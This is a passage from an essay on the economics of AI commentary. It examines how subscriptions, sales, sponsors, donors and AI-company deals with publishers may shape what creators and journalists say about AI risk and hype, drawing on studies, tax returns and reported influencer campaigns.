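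So relying more on subscribers didn't improve these newspapers. A publication about AI that lost its advertising might likewise keep up its output with fewer reporters, perhaps by running more opinion and more rewritten announcements. Angelucci and Cagé measured the amount of journalism, not its slant, so the French study doesn't show whether such a publication would become more alarmed or more enthusiastic.

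Martin and colleagues studied which articles make people pay. The newspaper they studied blocked readers who had opened more than a few free articles in a month or two. Readers couldn't see how many they had left, so which article they were blocked from was partly a matter of luck. Comparing blocked and unblocked readers therefore shows which articles people would pay to continue. Readers were willing to pay about twice as much for the average article by a local news reporter as for one by an entertainment reporter. In a simulation with a fixed number of journalists, a newspaper maximizing visits moved staff from local news to entertainment, while one maximizing subscription income did the reverse.

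Results from newspapers that introduced paywalls are less encouraging. *How digital paywalls shape news coverage* (Dhillon, Panda and Hemphill, 2025) followed 17 regional US newspapers from 2006 to 2022. After introducing a paywall, newspapers published 5.1% fewer local news articles and 2.2% fewer soft news articles, such as those on entertainment and sport. In cities with fewer than 500,000 people, local news fell by 12.8%.

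The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because the simulation held the number of journalists constant, while many real newspapers put up paywalls when they were short of money and cutting staff. Dhillon and colleagues note that output had already dipped slightly before the paywalls. But local news fell more than soft news, which the simulation would not lead us to expect. The safest conclusion is that clicks are a poor measure of what people will pay for. An AI newsletter that chose its subjects by page views might attract many visitors but few subscribers.

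### Audience capture

Audience capture, a creator's drift towards what paying followers already want to hear, is easier to suspect than to demonstrate. A newsletter writer who becomes more alarmed about AI over three years may be responding to what subscribers want, or may have changed their mind because AI improved.

The best evidence comes from social media, where researchers can compare the likes a post receives with what its author writes next. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with US conservatives. When a hateful post received more upvotes, its author's next post was less likely to be hateful, but their posts over the following week were more likely to be. The delay may have occurred because users posted again before seeing all their upvotes.

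Earlier studies reviewed by Markowitz and Taylor also conflict. A study of more than 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government found that uncivil tweets got more likes and that politicians responded by "doubling down" on incivility. But a study of Gab, a network similar to Parler, found no link between the likes on a hateful post and how toxic its author was over the next three months.

The makeup of the audience may explain some of this. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023), in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, simulated people who post at one of five positions on a political scale and gradually learn which position gets the best response. Each had 50 followers, spread evenly over the scale. Over 20 rounds, the share of posts at the two extremes fell from 40% to 29% when people saw only likes, and to 10% when they also saw dislikes. Even with only likes, people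 moved towards the middle because a moderate post is never very far from anyone's opinion.

A newsletter's paying readers are unlikely to be spread as evenly across positions as the followers in the simulation. There, the chance that a follower likes a post is 0.9 × e^(−distance), where distance is the number of steps between their positions. With followers spread evenly, a post in the middle gets about 18 likes and one at an extreme gets about 14. If 30 of the 50 followers are instead at one extreme and the other 20 are one step in, a post at that extreme gets about 34 likes and one in the middle gets about 10. An author who learns from feedback would therefore become more moderate with the first audience but more extreme with the second.

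Cancellations could make an audience lopsided even if it began balanced. Suppose a newsletter with an alarmed tone has 500 subscribers who are alarmed about AI and 500 who are unsure. Each month, 2% of the alarmed group and 5% of the unsure group cancel. If nobody new joins, after two years 308 alarmed subscribers and 146 unsure ones remain, so 68% of the audience is alarmed. If the writer then asks readers what they want, a larger share of the answers will come from alarmed readers. An enthusiastic or dismissive newsletter would lose its doubters in the same way.

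These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above followed writers who earn their living from subscriptions. A good test would compare what newsletter writers said about AI before and after they began to charge, with free newsletters over the same months as a control. News about AI reaches both groups, so this would separate its effect from the effect of charging readers.

### AI newsletters and podcasts as businesses

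Committed audiences exist for very different views of AI, from Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* to Kat Tenbarge's sceptical newsletter.

*Doom Debates* would need about 1,790 members at all times to cover its production costs of $150,000 a year from YouTube memberships alone. Each member would pay $10 a month, which comes to $84 a year after YouTube's share. If 5% of members cancelled each month, the show would need about 90 new ones a month to replace them. If one in every thousand new viewers joined, it would need 90,000 new viewers a month.

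*Doom Debates* earns about $5,000 a year from advertising, which suggests roughly 180,000 views a month at $2.30 per thousand. About half of those views would have to come from first-time viewers, a large share for a show with a regular audience. That helps explain why the show depends on donors. A show that costs less to produce could support itself with far fewer members. One person who needs $50,000 a year could manage with about 600 members, and would have good reason to know what they like.

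### Two essays from February 2026

Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* reached far more people than most newsletters do. The essay, about 5,000 words long, had more than 20 million views on X within a day and 65 million within about two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a critical reply in a newsletter about AI in business. Fortune republished the essay. Nine days after critics at that newsletter and elsewhere began to respond, Fortune was also carrying the reply by Chilson and Frazier, so it could attract readers with both sides of the argument.

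Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the writing tool HyperWrite, and backs the AI companies Etched and AgentRelay, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). *Something big is being sold*, a critic's blog post, adds that he runs a fund that invests in AI infrastructure and developer tools. Shumer himself said he wrote the essay to explain AI to his parents after failing to find anything both accurate and easy to follow.

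The essay would be an odd advertisement for HyperWrite, since it sent readers to ChatGPT and Claude instead. It makes more sense as promotion for someone who invests in AI generally or wants a larger following. Someone who sincerely wanted to warn their parents might also write it.

Going viral is an inefficient way to find subscribers. Martin and colleagues divided their newspaper's visitors into three groups by reading history, and estimated that a subscription offer was worth about 140 times as much to the average visitor in the keenest group as in the least keen. For the two keener groups, about 95% of that value came from access to everything the newspaper published besides the article they had been trying to read. Most people who saw Shumer's essay had probably never heard of him. But if one in 100,000 of its 80 million views led to a $20 monthly subscription, the essay would bring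 in 800 subscribers and $16,000 a month. Sign-ups and cancellations at HyperWrite before and after the essay would show whether anything like that happened.

Citrini Research's essays are tied more directly to its income, because it sells investment research by subscription. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini presented as a scenario and not a prediction, looks back from 2028 on an economy in which AI has replaced so many office workers that spending and share prices collapse. Shares in several software and payments companies fell on the first trading day after it was published. Many commentators blamed the essay, although no one can tell from one day's prices how much of the fall it caused.

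A free essay that moves share prices is excellent publicity for a firm that sells research to investors. Those investors can check its stock recommendations against the market within months, and by Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, this should keep the recommendations fairly honest. The scenario is much harder to hold against the firm, because nobody can check it before 2028, and if the crisis never comes, Citrini can point out that it never predicted one.

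## Merchandise, books, courses and speaking fees

A subscriber pays a small amount every month, but someone who buys a course or books a speaker may pay hundreds or thousands of dollars at once, so a creator can earn a living from a few committed buyers.

*Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) connects this to a 2008 essay by Kevin Kelly. Kelly suggested that an artist or inventor could make a living from 1,000 "true fans" who each spent a day's wages a year on their work. If a day's wages are $200, that comes to $200,000 a year. A creator who earns $2.30 per thousand views from advertising would need about 87 million views to make as much. The table makes the same comparison for single sales, using invented profit figures.

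| One sale | Seller's profit | Views that would earn the same from advertising |
|---|---|---|
| A mug | $10 | 4,300 |
| An online course | $500 | 217,000 |
| A paid talk | $20,000 | 8.7 million |

Suppose a video about AI gets a million views and one viewer in 10,000 buys the $500 course. The 100 buyers bring in $50,000, and advertising brings in $2,300. A video with half the views but twice as many buyers would earn $1,150 less from advertising and $50,000 more from course sales.

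The kind of content that helps a creator sell a product depends on the product. People wear a slogan on a T-shirt partly to show whose side they are on, so videos that give viewers a group to belong to help sell T-shirts. A course sells best to people who feel they are falling behind and have little time to catch up. Conference organisers want to fill the room, so they probably prefer a famous speaker with a firm prediction to one who would spend the hour on uncertainties. Hua and colleagues think that making income depend less on views could improve videos, because creators would no longer need to please everyone, but could also encourage divisive ones.

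### What YouTube channels sell

Hua and colleagues searched the descriptions under 71 million videos for ways of earning money outside YouTube. The videos came from about 136,000 English-language channels, each with at least 10,000 subscribers in 2019.

Two of the researchers read a sample of 3,373 descriptions and sorted the sources of income they found into four groups: the channel's own products, affiliate marketing (commission on other people's products), donations and cryptocurrency. To classify the rest, they used the words in front of each link. If "merch" often comes before a link to the T-shirt site Teespring, other sites that follow the word "merch" probably sell merchandise too. An algorithm started with a few known words and sites and used these links between them to label others. The researchers checked the donation sites by hand, because the algorithm had put too many sites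 in that group, and found cryptocurrency by searching for valid wallet addresses.

In a check of 400 links, 91.5% had the right label. Accuracy was lowest for affiliate marketing, at 75%, mostly because the method misclassified creators' own products as other people's. A typical error was an Amazon link to a book the creator had written, and such errors would matter in any study of people who write books about AI.

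Hua and colleagues also compared 479 "problematic" channels, which earlier researchers had classed as far-right or anti-feminist, with channels that had similar subjects, starting years, output and views.

| Source of income | All videos | All channels | Problematic channels | Similar channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate marketing | 11.3% | 51.2% | About equal | About equal |
| Donations | 8.1% | 28.4% | 48% | 28% |
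| Channel's own products | 3.0% | 11.3% | 17% | 11% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.2% | 0.7% | 11% | 2% |
| Any of these | 18.4% | 60.6% | 68% | 56% |

The problematic channels relied more on their followers for income, but this doesn't prove that extreme videos sell more goods. YouTube withdraws advertising from videos that break its rules, so these creators had more reason to look for money elsewhere. The 97 channels that linked to the membership site Patreon had a median lifetime income there of only $5,540, although Honey Badger Radio, a men's rights channel, made an estimated $260,000 in six years.

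The study has no group of channels about AI. In the closest group, science and technology, 78% of channels had used affiliate links and only 9% had sold their own products. A channel that earns commission on software has a reason to be enthusiastic about it, so affiliate income probably encourages AI hype more than doom. Repeating the study on today's AI channels could test this by comparing the links under alarmed, enthusiastic and neutral videos.

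Sales may also affect how much creators publish. In the year after they first added such links, channels made an average of 63 videos, compared with 44 for similar channels that hadn't added any. The extra income may have paid for the extra work, or the creators may have added the links when they decided to take YouTube more seriously.

### Infowars

Infowars, the show run by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, is the clearest case of using alarm to sell goods. Its YouTube channel had more than 30,000 videos and 2 million subscribers before YouTube banned it in 2018. Jones wasn't eligible for advertising income from the channel, but Hua and colleagues report that he made millions of dollars a year, mainly from supplements and other products sold online.

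Supplements suit an alarming show because a viewer who is worried about their health can buy some and feel safer. A viewer who believes superhuman AI will kill everyone can't buy anything for protection, and a creator who offered such a product would undermine the warning. Creators can still sell books and T-shirts or ask for donations, which let people support a cause but don't make them safer.

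Warnings about job losses are easier to turn into sales than warnings about extinction. Someone who expects AI to take their job within two years might well pay for a course or a chatbot subscription, and Matt Shumer's essay recommended a subscription. The Infowars comparison therefore fits predictions of mass unemployment better, but even there we can't tell from one successful business how many other alarming shows tried to sell things and failed.

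### Courses that promise income from AI

Hype can sell a course even more directly, by promising that AI will make the buyer rich. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* describes a flood of AI-generated social media stories about new millionaires in July 2026. One is about Mira, an online character who supposedly gets 30 million views a week on TikTok and Instagram. An energy drink company supposedly paid $6,500 to sponsor one post. At that price, making $400,000 in a weekend would take 62 sponsored posts.

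Stories like these are good advertisements for courses on how to do the same. The seller earns money when students enrol, whether or not the students ever earn anything. If 200 people pay $500 each, the seller can truthfully claim to the next group to have made $100,000 from AI.

Some people, including Adavia Davis, earn a lot from AI-made videos, but one person's income is a poor guide to what a typical student will make, especially if thousands of students then produce the same kind of video. A prospective student would learn more from the median income of everyone who took the course a year earlier. A seller who believed in the method could charge students a share of what they earn with it instead of an upfront fee.

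### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked readers to preorder the book months before publication. Preorders count towards first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller list. They also influence how many copies the publisher prints. The publishers had told Soares that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list, and that 20,000 would be "a big deal".

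In the appeal, Soares called the book a big push to change the world's course and wrote, "I don't know how many more chances we'll get." One reader ordered ten copies, calling it the most cost-effective way to help they had seen in a long time, then decided to cancel after learning that bulk orders don't count. Another thought the title would put off almost everyone, but that the book could still become a bestseller even if 99% of people rejected it, because about 10,000 sales in a week would be enough.

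Soares wanted the book to reach a much broader audience than that, and told readers that its focus groups had consisted of people who knew nothing about the subject. MIRI also had an advertising budget and professional publicists, which a nonprofit can justify even if the extra sales don't cover the cost.

In September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares described the book as an "instant bestseller" and gave away 1,000 electronic copies. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) had offered to support reading groups, possibly with free copies. Giveaways suit people who want to spread an argument, but publishers also use them to promote books.

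Bestseller status doesn't show how many copies a book has sold, so any estimate of the authors' income rests on assumptions. Under common publishing terms, they would receive 10% of the $30 hardcover price on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. They would then earn $78,750 between them on 20,000 copies, before any agent's fee.

*Avi Brach-Neufeld's Shortform* asked whether the book's proceeds would go to MIRI or another charity, and argued that people who urge others to buy a book "for the good of humanity" shouldn't profit from it. MIRI's 2024 tax return doesn't show where the proceeds went, because the book came out in September 2025. The 2025 return should be more useful, since the form has a line for royalties, but it wouldn't include anything the publisher paid directly to the authors.

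### Panic as a business

In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 Techdirt article, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the worst doomers are those for whom panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". Weiss-Blatt names Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and doubts that either would admit to being wrong if the catastrophe never came. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at least uses frightening talk to market real products, Weiss-Blatt writes.

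*The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reviews a documentary that opened in cinemas in March 2026. Weiss-Blatt considers Harris one of the film's biggest beneficiaries. The film ends with his call to action and a code that sends viewers to a website. The review also quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says the people behind AI anxiety know they lack evidence and carry on because believers "are a market".

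Weiss-Blatt is right that a person whose career is warning about AI would have a lot to lose by stopping. But neither article offers evidence that Harris or Yudkowsky would say anything different without the money, and Silva can't know what they privately believe. The articles give no figures for Harris's salary, speaking fees or income from films. They do report a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but it went to the Center for Humane Technology, not to Harris personally. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would be for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* was for climate change.

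Some of Weiss-Blatt's other reporting counts against a purely financial explanation. Stop AI, a volunteer-run protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, also expects AI to kill everyone. It describes itself as poor, and one of its founders spent four months in a homeless shelter. Weiss-Blatt presents the group as an exception in a well-funded movement, but the group shows that people can hold these beliefs, and give up a great deal for them, without being paid.

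### What Yudkowsky earns

Yudkowsky is the better test of Weiss-Blatt's charge because US nonprofits must publish what they pay their leaders. According to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), he earned $599,970 in 2024. On the royalty terms assumed above, the book would have to sell about 269,000 hardcovers for his half of the royalties to match that salary.

Most of MIRI's $1.53 million income in 2024 came from investments rather than sales. The category that includes book sales brought in only $44,991. Donors gave $595,907, slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay. MIRI spent $6.51 million that year, so it relied heavily on savings from earlier years.

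After the book came out, MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped to raise $6 million, including $1.6 million from a matching grant. MIRI later reported that supporters had given just over $1.8 million. This secured the whole grant but fell far short of the $4.4 million it wanted from them, even though the book was a bestseller.

Yudkowsky's pay used to be much lower. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a summary of MIRI's tax returns, lists $573,477 for 2023 and a total of $2,413,346 over 11 returns. The average for the other nine is about $138,000. MIRI moved from technical research to public warnings after about 2022. Higher pay alongside more public alarm fits Weiss-Blatt's charge, but Yudkowsky had been worried about AI for two decades by then.

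In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for making claims that nobody can test. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, and one reader commented under a repost of the essay that this made their arguments hard to trust. Another replied that the same logic applied to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low.

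Yudkowsky answered that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who was paying for rapid progress towards powerful AI, that safety might need work first. In the early 2020s he said that technical safety research would not finish in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. He also disclosed a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, intended partly to give him enough savings to speak freely or change course.

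The 2001 change is better evidence of independence because it risked upsetting the funder. The later change made Yudkowsky's message more alarming, so it can't show whether he would be willing to make it less alarming. The gift reduces the financial pressure, but someone who has spent most of their life on a cause would lose more than a salary by abandoning it.

The readers also disagreed about what the two could earn elsewhere. One thought their experience at MIRI was useless to other employers. Another pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily return to the industry for more money. A co-founder of Mechanize guessed that Yudkowsky could easily find another $600,000 job unrelated to AI risk, and called the idea that money had meaningfully influenced Yudkowsky's views "very weak". The co-founder admitted to having far more to gain financially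 from the opposite view, but thought people's opinions on AI depend much more on their social circle than on their income.

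## Sponsors and donors who pay for a message

Sponsors and donors with a message pay for what a video argues, so they can fund content that no audience would have paid for. Ordinary advertisers pay to appear next to a video and care mainly about who is watching.

Suppose an explainer about AI risk costs $10,000 to make. At $2.30 per thousand views, advertising would cover the cost after about 4.3 million views. If only 50,000 people watch, the video earns $115. But a donor willing to give 20 cents for each person who hears the argument would pay the whole $10,000. A company that wants 50,000 people to hear how useful its software is might do the same.

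Creators have good reason to want sponsorship money. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), Drew Spartz of Species reported earning $4 to $7 per thousand views from advertising and estimated that sponsorship pays five to ten times as much, or roughly $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views.

### Paying for videos about AI risk

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that funded the Center for Humane Technology, started an accelerator for digital media in 2025. It has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished.

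The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants to fund creators who already have a following. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* lists three subjects that have had priority since September 2026: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and the possible loss of control over it. A creator who wanted to explain why these dangers are exaggerated would need another funder. FLI is open about its aims and may well choose people who already agree with it, so its money probably has more effect on who gets heard than on what any one creator believes.

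ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors individual videos. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, it calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. ControlAI paid for access to SciShow's audience, which is large for episodes on almost any subject, so these numbers don't show a hidden demand for ControlAI's message.

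The sponsored SciShow message reached nearly two million people through a presenter who doubts it. Hank Green, who made the deal, told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and wants viewers to hear a variety of views.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying single videos. According to its page for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, it offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production. For eight weeks in early 2026, fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's impact on society. That could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe, so the rule didn't require a particular conclusion. One of the founders reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views.

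After the programme, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and similar groups. The prospect of this money may have influenced fellows more than the content rule did. A fellow who concluded after eight weeks that the danger was small would have kept to the rule, but would have had fewer funders to approach afterwards. The organisers also select for interest in the cause. *Meet the Fellows*, which introduces the 14 members of the second cohort, lists past engagement with AI safety among the qualities they looked for.

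Small creators cost much less. Under a proposal on the funding site Manifund, 100 creators would make about 275 videos for $55,000, or $200 a video. The projected cost was $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, which would be roughly twice what a creator on the median advertising rate earns from YouTube for the same views.

Some offers dictate far more of the content. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a popular YouTube channel, said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. 虎嗅网 reports that the script was already written and specified the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. She refused. The firm would not reveal its client, so there is no way to tell whether any of the groups above was behind the offer.

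### Paying for optimism

Build American AI is a dark-money group, which means it does not have to reveal its donors. It campaigns against strict AI regulation and has links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. WIRED reported that the group made the $5,000 offers for optimistic posts and supplied sample scripts. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, reproduces part of the report. One influencer told followers "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Another, Uche Madson, told 412,000 Instagram followers that "it's important we invest in American AI".

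A briefing document shows that the group had been targeting left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family, and wanted to widen its reach. These creators' followers did not come to them for AI policy. That probably makes the message more valuable to the payer, since people who follow the subject closely have already heard the argument and may have an answer to it.

Companies with products to sell pay much more. CNBC reported that Google and Microsoft had paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for partnerships lasting several months. A creator would need about 217 million views to earn $500,000 from advertising at the median rate. A creator who lost such a deal by joking about the sponsor's chatbot could lose more than years of advertising income.

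The largest set of paid posts about AI so far came to light in November 2026. Philip Dowdell describes it in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Dowdell noticed that many influencers' shortened links passed through the same tracking site before reaching the promoted article. Many of the final addresses carried a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. These links led to more than 8,000 posts, mostly on subjects other than AI.

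Over 80 influencers apparently took part in about two dozen AI campaigns. The most common messages were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the US government was right about selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't identify its clients. Dowdell infers the clients from whose interests the articles served and, in one case, from a post that named Build American AI. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) also treats the payments as an allegation. Urban Legend declined to comment.

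Urban Legend promises creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation, according to terms that Dowdell found in archived code from 2023. Creators earn more by making the message more clickable, so they have the same reason to exaggerate as creators funded by advertising, but the client chooses the claim.

### Minutes of attention per dollar

A donor who pays for videos has no sales figures to show whether they worked. Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen, one of the people behind the site, tried to fill the gap in 2025 with a measure modelled on the work of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, defines it as:

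quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by cost gives a score per dollar. Qa measures audience quality. A random person in the world scores 1, and influential or talented viewers score higher. Qf measures how well and how fully the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on AI safety. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the funder most wants to spread.

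Suppose 100,000 people open a 15-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of 500,000 minutes. With an audience weight of 4, a fidelity weight of 0.5 and a perfect match on message, the video scores 1 million quality-adjusted minutes. If it cost $10,000, that is 100 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. Part of the gap comes from the weights, because every channel in the study had an audience weight of at least 2, while the 10 and the 8 are unweighted minutes.

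Most of the argument was about the inputs. Abramovitch assumed Miles's costs were about $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, and estimated how long people had watched. Miles replied with different figures, and the table shows how much difference they make before any quality weights.

| Figures for Robert Miles's videos | Minutes watched | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
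| Miles's own channel | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 |
| Miles's channel and Computerphile videos | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid time, which is reasonable because people can't work unpaid forever. The last row is also too generous, because Computerphile is someone else's channel and presumably had its own costs. Still, the score can rise fifteenfold after one reply, so it is not yet reliable enough to use for deciding who gets a grant.

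Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short clips about AI safety, disputed the study's data and weights. The study had understated the time people spent watching Trazzi's TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. It also gave a minute of Miles's videos 60 times the weight of a minute on Trazzi's YouTube channel, even though the channel's second most watched video was an interview with Miles. Miles got a high weight partly because, when about 50 people were asked which AI safety YouTubers they knew, mostly at social events in San Francisco, all of them mentioned Miles first.

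The ranking also changed when a commenter, Michael Dickens, counted views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217 views per dollar, and *Doom Debates* came last with 1. Its host, Liron Shapira, objected that both methods undervalue a young show that may grow. Abramovitch had decided not to count future growth because every creator would claim to expect it.

Abramovitch acknowledged these weaknesses, invited readers to enter their own weights and said the results should not cause large shifts in funding. Others have used similar figures with fewer reservations. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, a plan to pay 20 creators for three months, called a yield of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

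### What a funder would reward

Several commenters pointed out that the measure tracks viewing time rather than understanding. One compared it to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. YouTube can show that someone stayed for nine minutes, but not whether they understood the argument or remembered it a week later. Abramovitch agreed that the real aim was to get viewers to think, change careers, protest or write to the government, and treated minutes as a proxy for those outcomes.

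In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi suggests counting viewers' actions directly. The channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives with a tool built by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations. If it led to fewer than 2,000, the rate was below 0.15 emails per 100 views. Trazzi thinks Siliconversations succeeded because it relentlessly urged viewers to send emails.

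Counting the emails viewers send to politicians would also give creators a reason to be relentless. The count would give an email from someone who had heard a one-sided case the same weight as one from someone who had weighed the evidence, and it would leave out viewers who thought hard and decided not to write.

Neither formula has a factor for accuracy. Trazzi included accuracy in an earlier list of criteria, but came to think that the three quality weights captured most of that list. Fidelity comes closest, but a video can convey a false message clearly. Imagine two videos that differ only in their message. One explains that experts disagree about the risk of extinction, and the other says that extinction is nearly certain unless governments stop AI development. A funder who wants governments to stop AI might give the first a message weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so the second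 would score twice as high. A well-argued video concluding that the risk is low would have a negative score.

An industry group could use the same formula equally well by changing only the message weights, and the video about stopping AI would then get the negative score.

Abramovitch subtracts a channel's income from its costs, so the measure also brings back the incentives of advertising. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. Subtracting the income tripled its score. A donor who followed the ranking would therefore favour creators who already earn well from advertisements and sponsors, even though they need donors least.

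### Advertisers and news coverage

An advertiser can influence coverage without asking for anything in particular. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz studied mutual fund recommendations in the US press. Among funds with similar returns, fees and other characteristics, three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend those from companies that had advertised with them. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal showed no such pattern, perhaps because they depended much less on mutual fund advertising.

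Readers put more money into funds that the magazines mentioned favourably, but these mentions did not predict good returns. The harm was small because the funds the magazines would otherwise have recommended did about equally well. Companies might advertise where they expect favourable coverage, although the study's controls for earlier mentions make this less likely.

Car recalls are a clearer test, because readers want to know about a dangerous fault and the manufacturer would prefer that they didn't. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, a 2021 study by Graham Beattie and colleagues, found that US newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers reduced the bias, while online competition for advertising increased it.

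Both studies concern industries that had bought advertisements for decades, and neither covers AI companies. But the recall study suggests looking at how publishers cover AI failures. Missing coverage of a serious failure is harder to explain than favourable coverage of a new model, which might simply mean that the model is good. A researcher could take incidents in which an AI company's product caused harm and compare how much space they got from publishers with and without money from that company.

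### AI companies' money in newsrooms

AI companies pay publishers for the right to use their articles. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Washington Post and Vox Media also have agreements with OpenAI. A fee fixed for several years gives an AI company less day-to-day influence over a publisher than advertising does, because the company can't easily cancel the payment after a hostile article. Its influence is likely to grow when the contract comes up for renewal.

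Publishers that have deals with AI companies mostly promise independence and mention the deal where it is relevant. The Post's story about creators who warn of AI catastrophe notes its partnership with OpenAI just after describing an attack on Sam Altman's home. Vox tells readers that its reporting remains editorially independent. These disclosures are useful, but readers can't tell from them which stories an editor chose not to assign. A publisher can also have a financial incentive to cover an AI company critically. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, so it has a financial interest in a court finding that the company did wrong.

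In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology and business. It said the hosts would still choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and has blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home, now oversees the show. Hosts who fall out with their owner may lose the show, whereas a newspaper that loses an AI company's licence fee still has other income. OpenAI's promise therefore protects the hosts only as long as the company chooses to keep it.

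OpenAI also sponsors a training programme on using AI in newsrooms, which WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, runs for 128 editorial teams. WAN-IFRA tells applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that OpenAI does not intervene in the content, apart from specific skills that would be useful to the programme. The sponsorship seems unlikely to suppress a critical story, but it could make editors more comfortable with AI, and with OpenAI's products in particular, before they decide how to cover them.

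Donors worried about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to spend nine months at established news organisations. It offers $60,000 to $80,000 to people early in their careers and $90,000 to $110,000 to those with more experience, and lists Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and Time among earlier hosts (Tarbell Center, *Tarbell Fellow*). Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Tarbell says donors have no influence over what its fellows report.

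Supervision by the host newsroom's own editors is a stronger safeguard than that assurance, since they can reject a slanted article. But the funding can still increase the amount of coverage. A newsroom with one more AI reporter than it would have paid for itself will probably publish more about AI, including more about its dangers. That could still leave readers better informed if too few reporters covered AI to begin with.

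### Disclosure

US rules treat paid praise for a product differently from a paid argument. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires people who endorse a product to disclose clearly any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect its trust in the endorsement. This rule clearly covers creators whom Google or Microsoft pays to recommend AI tools.

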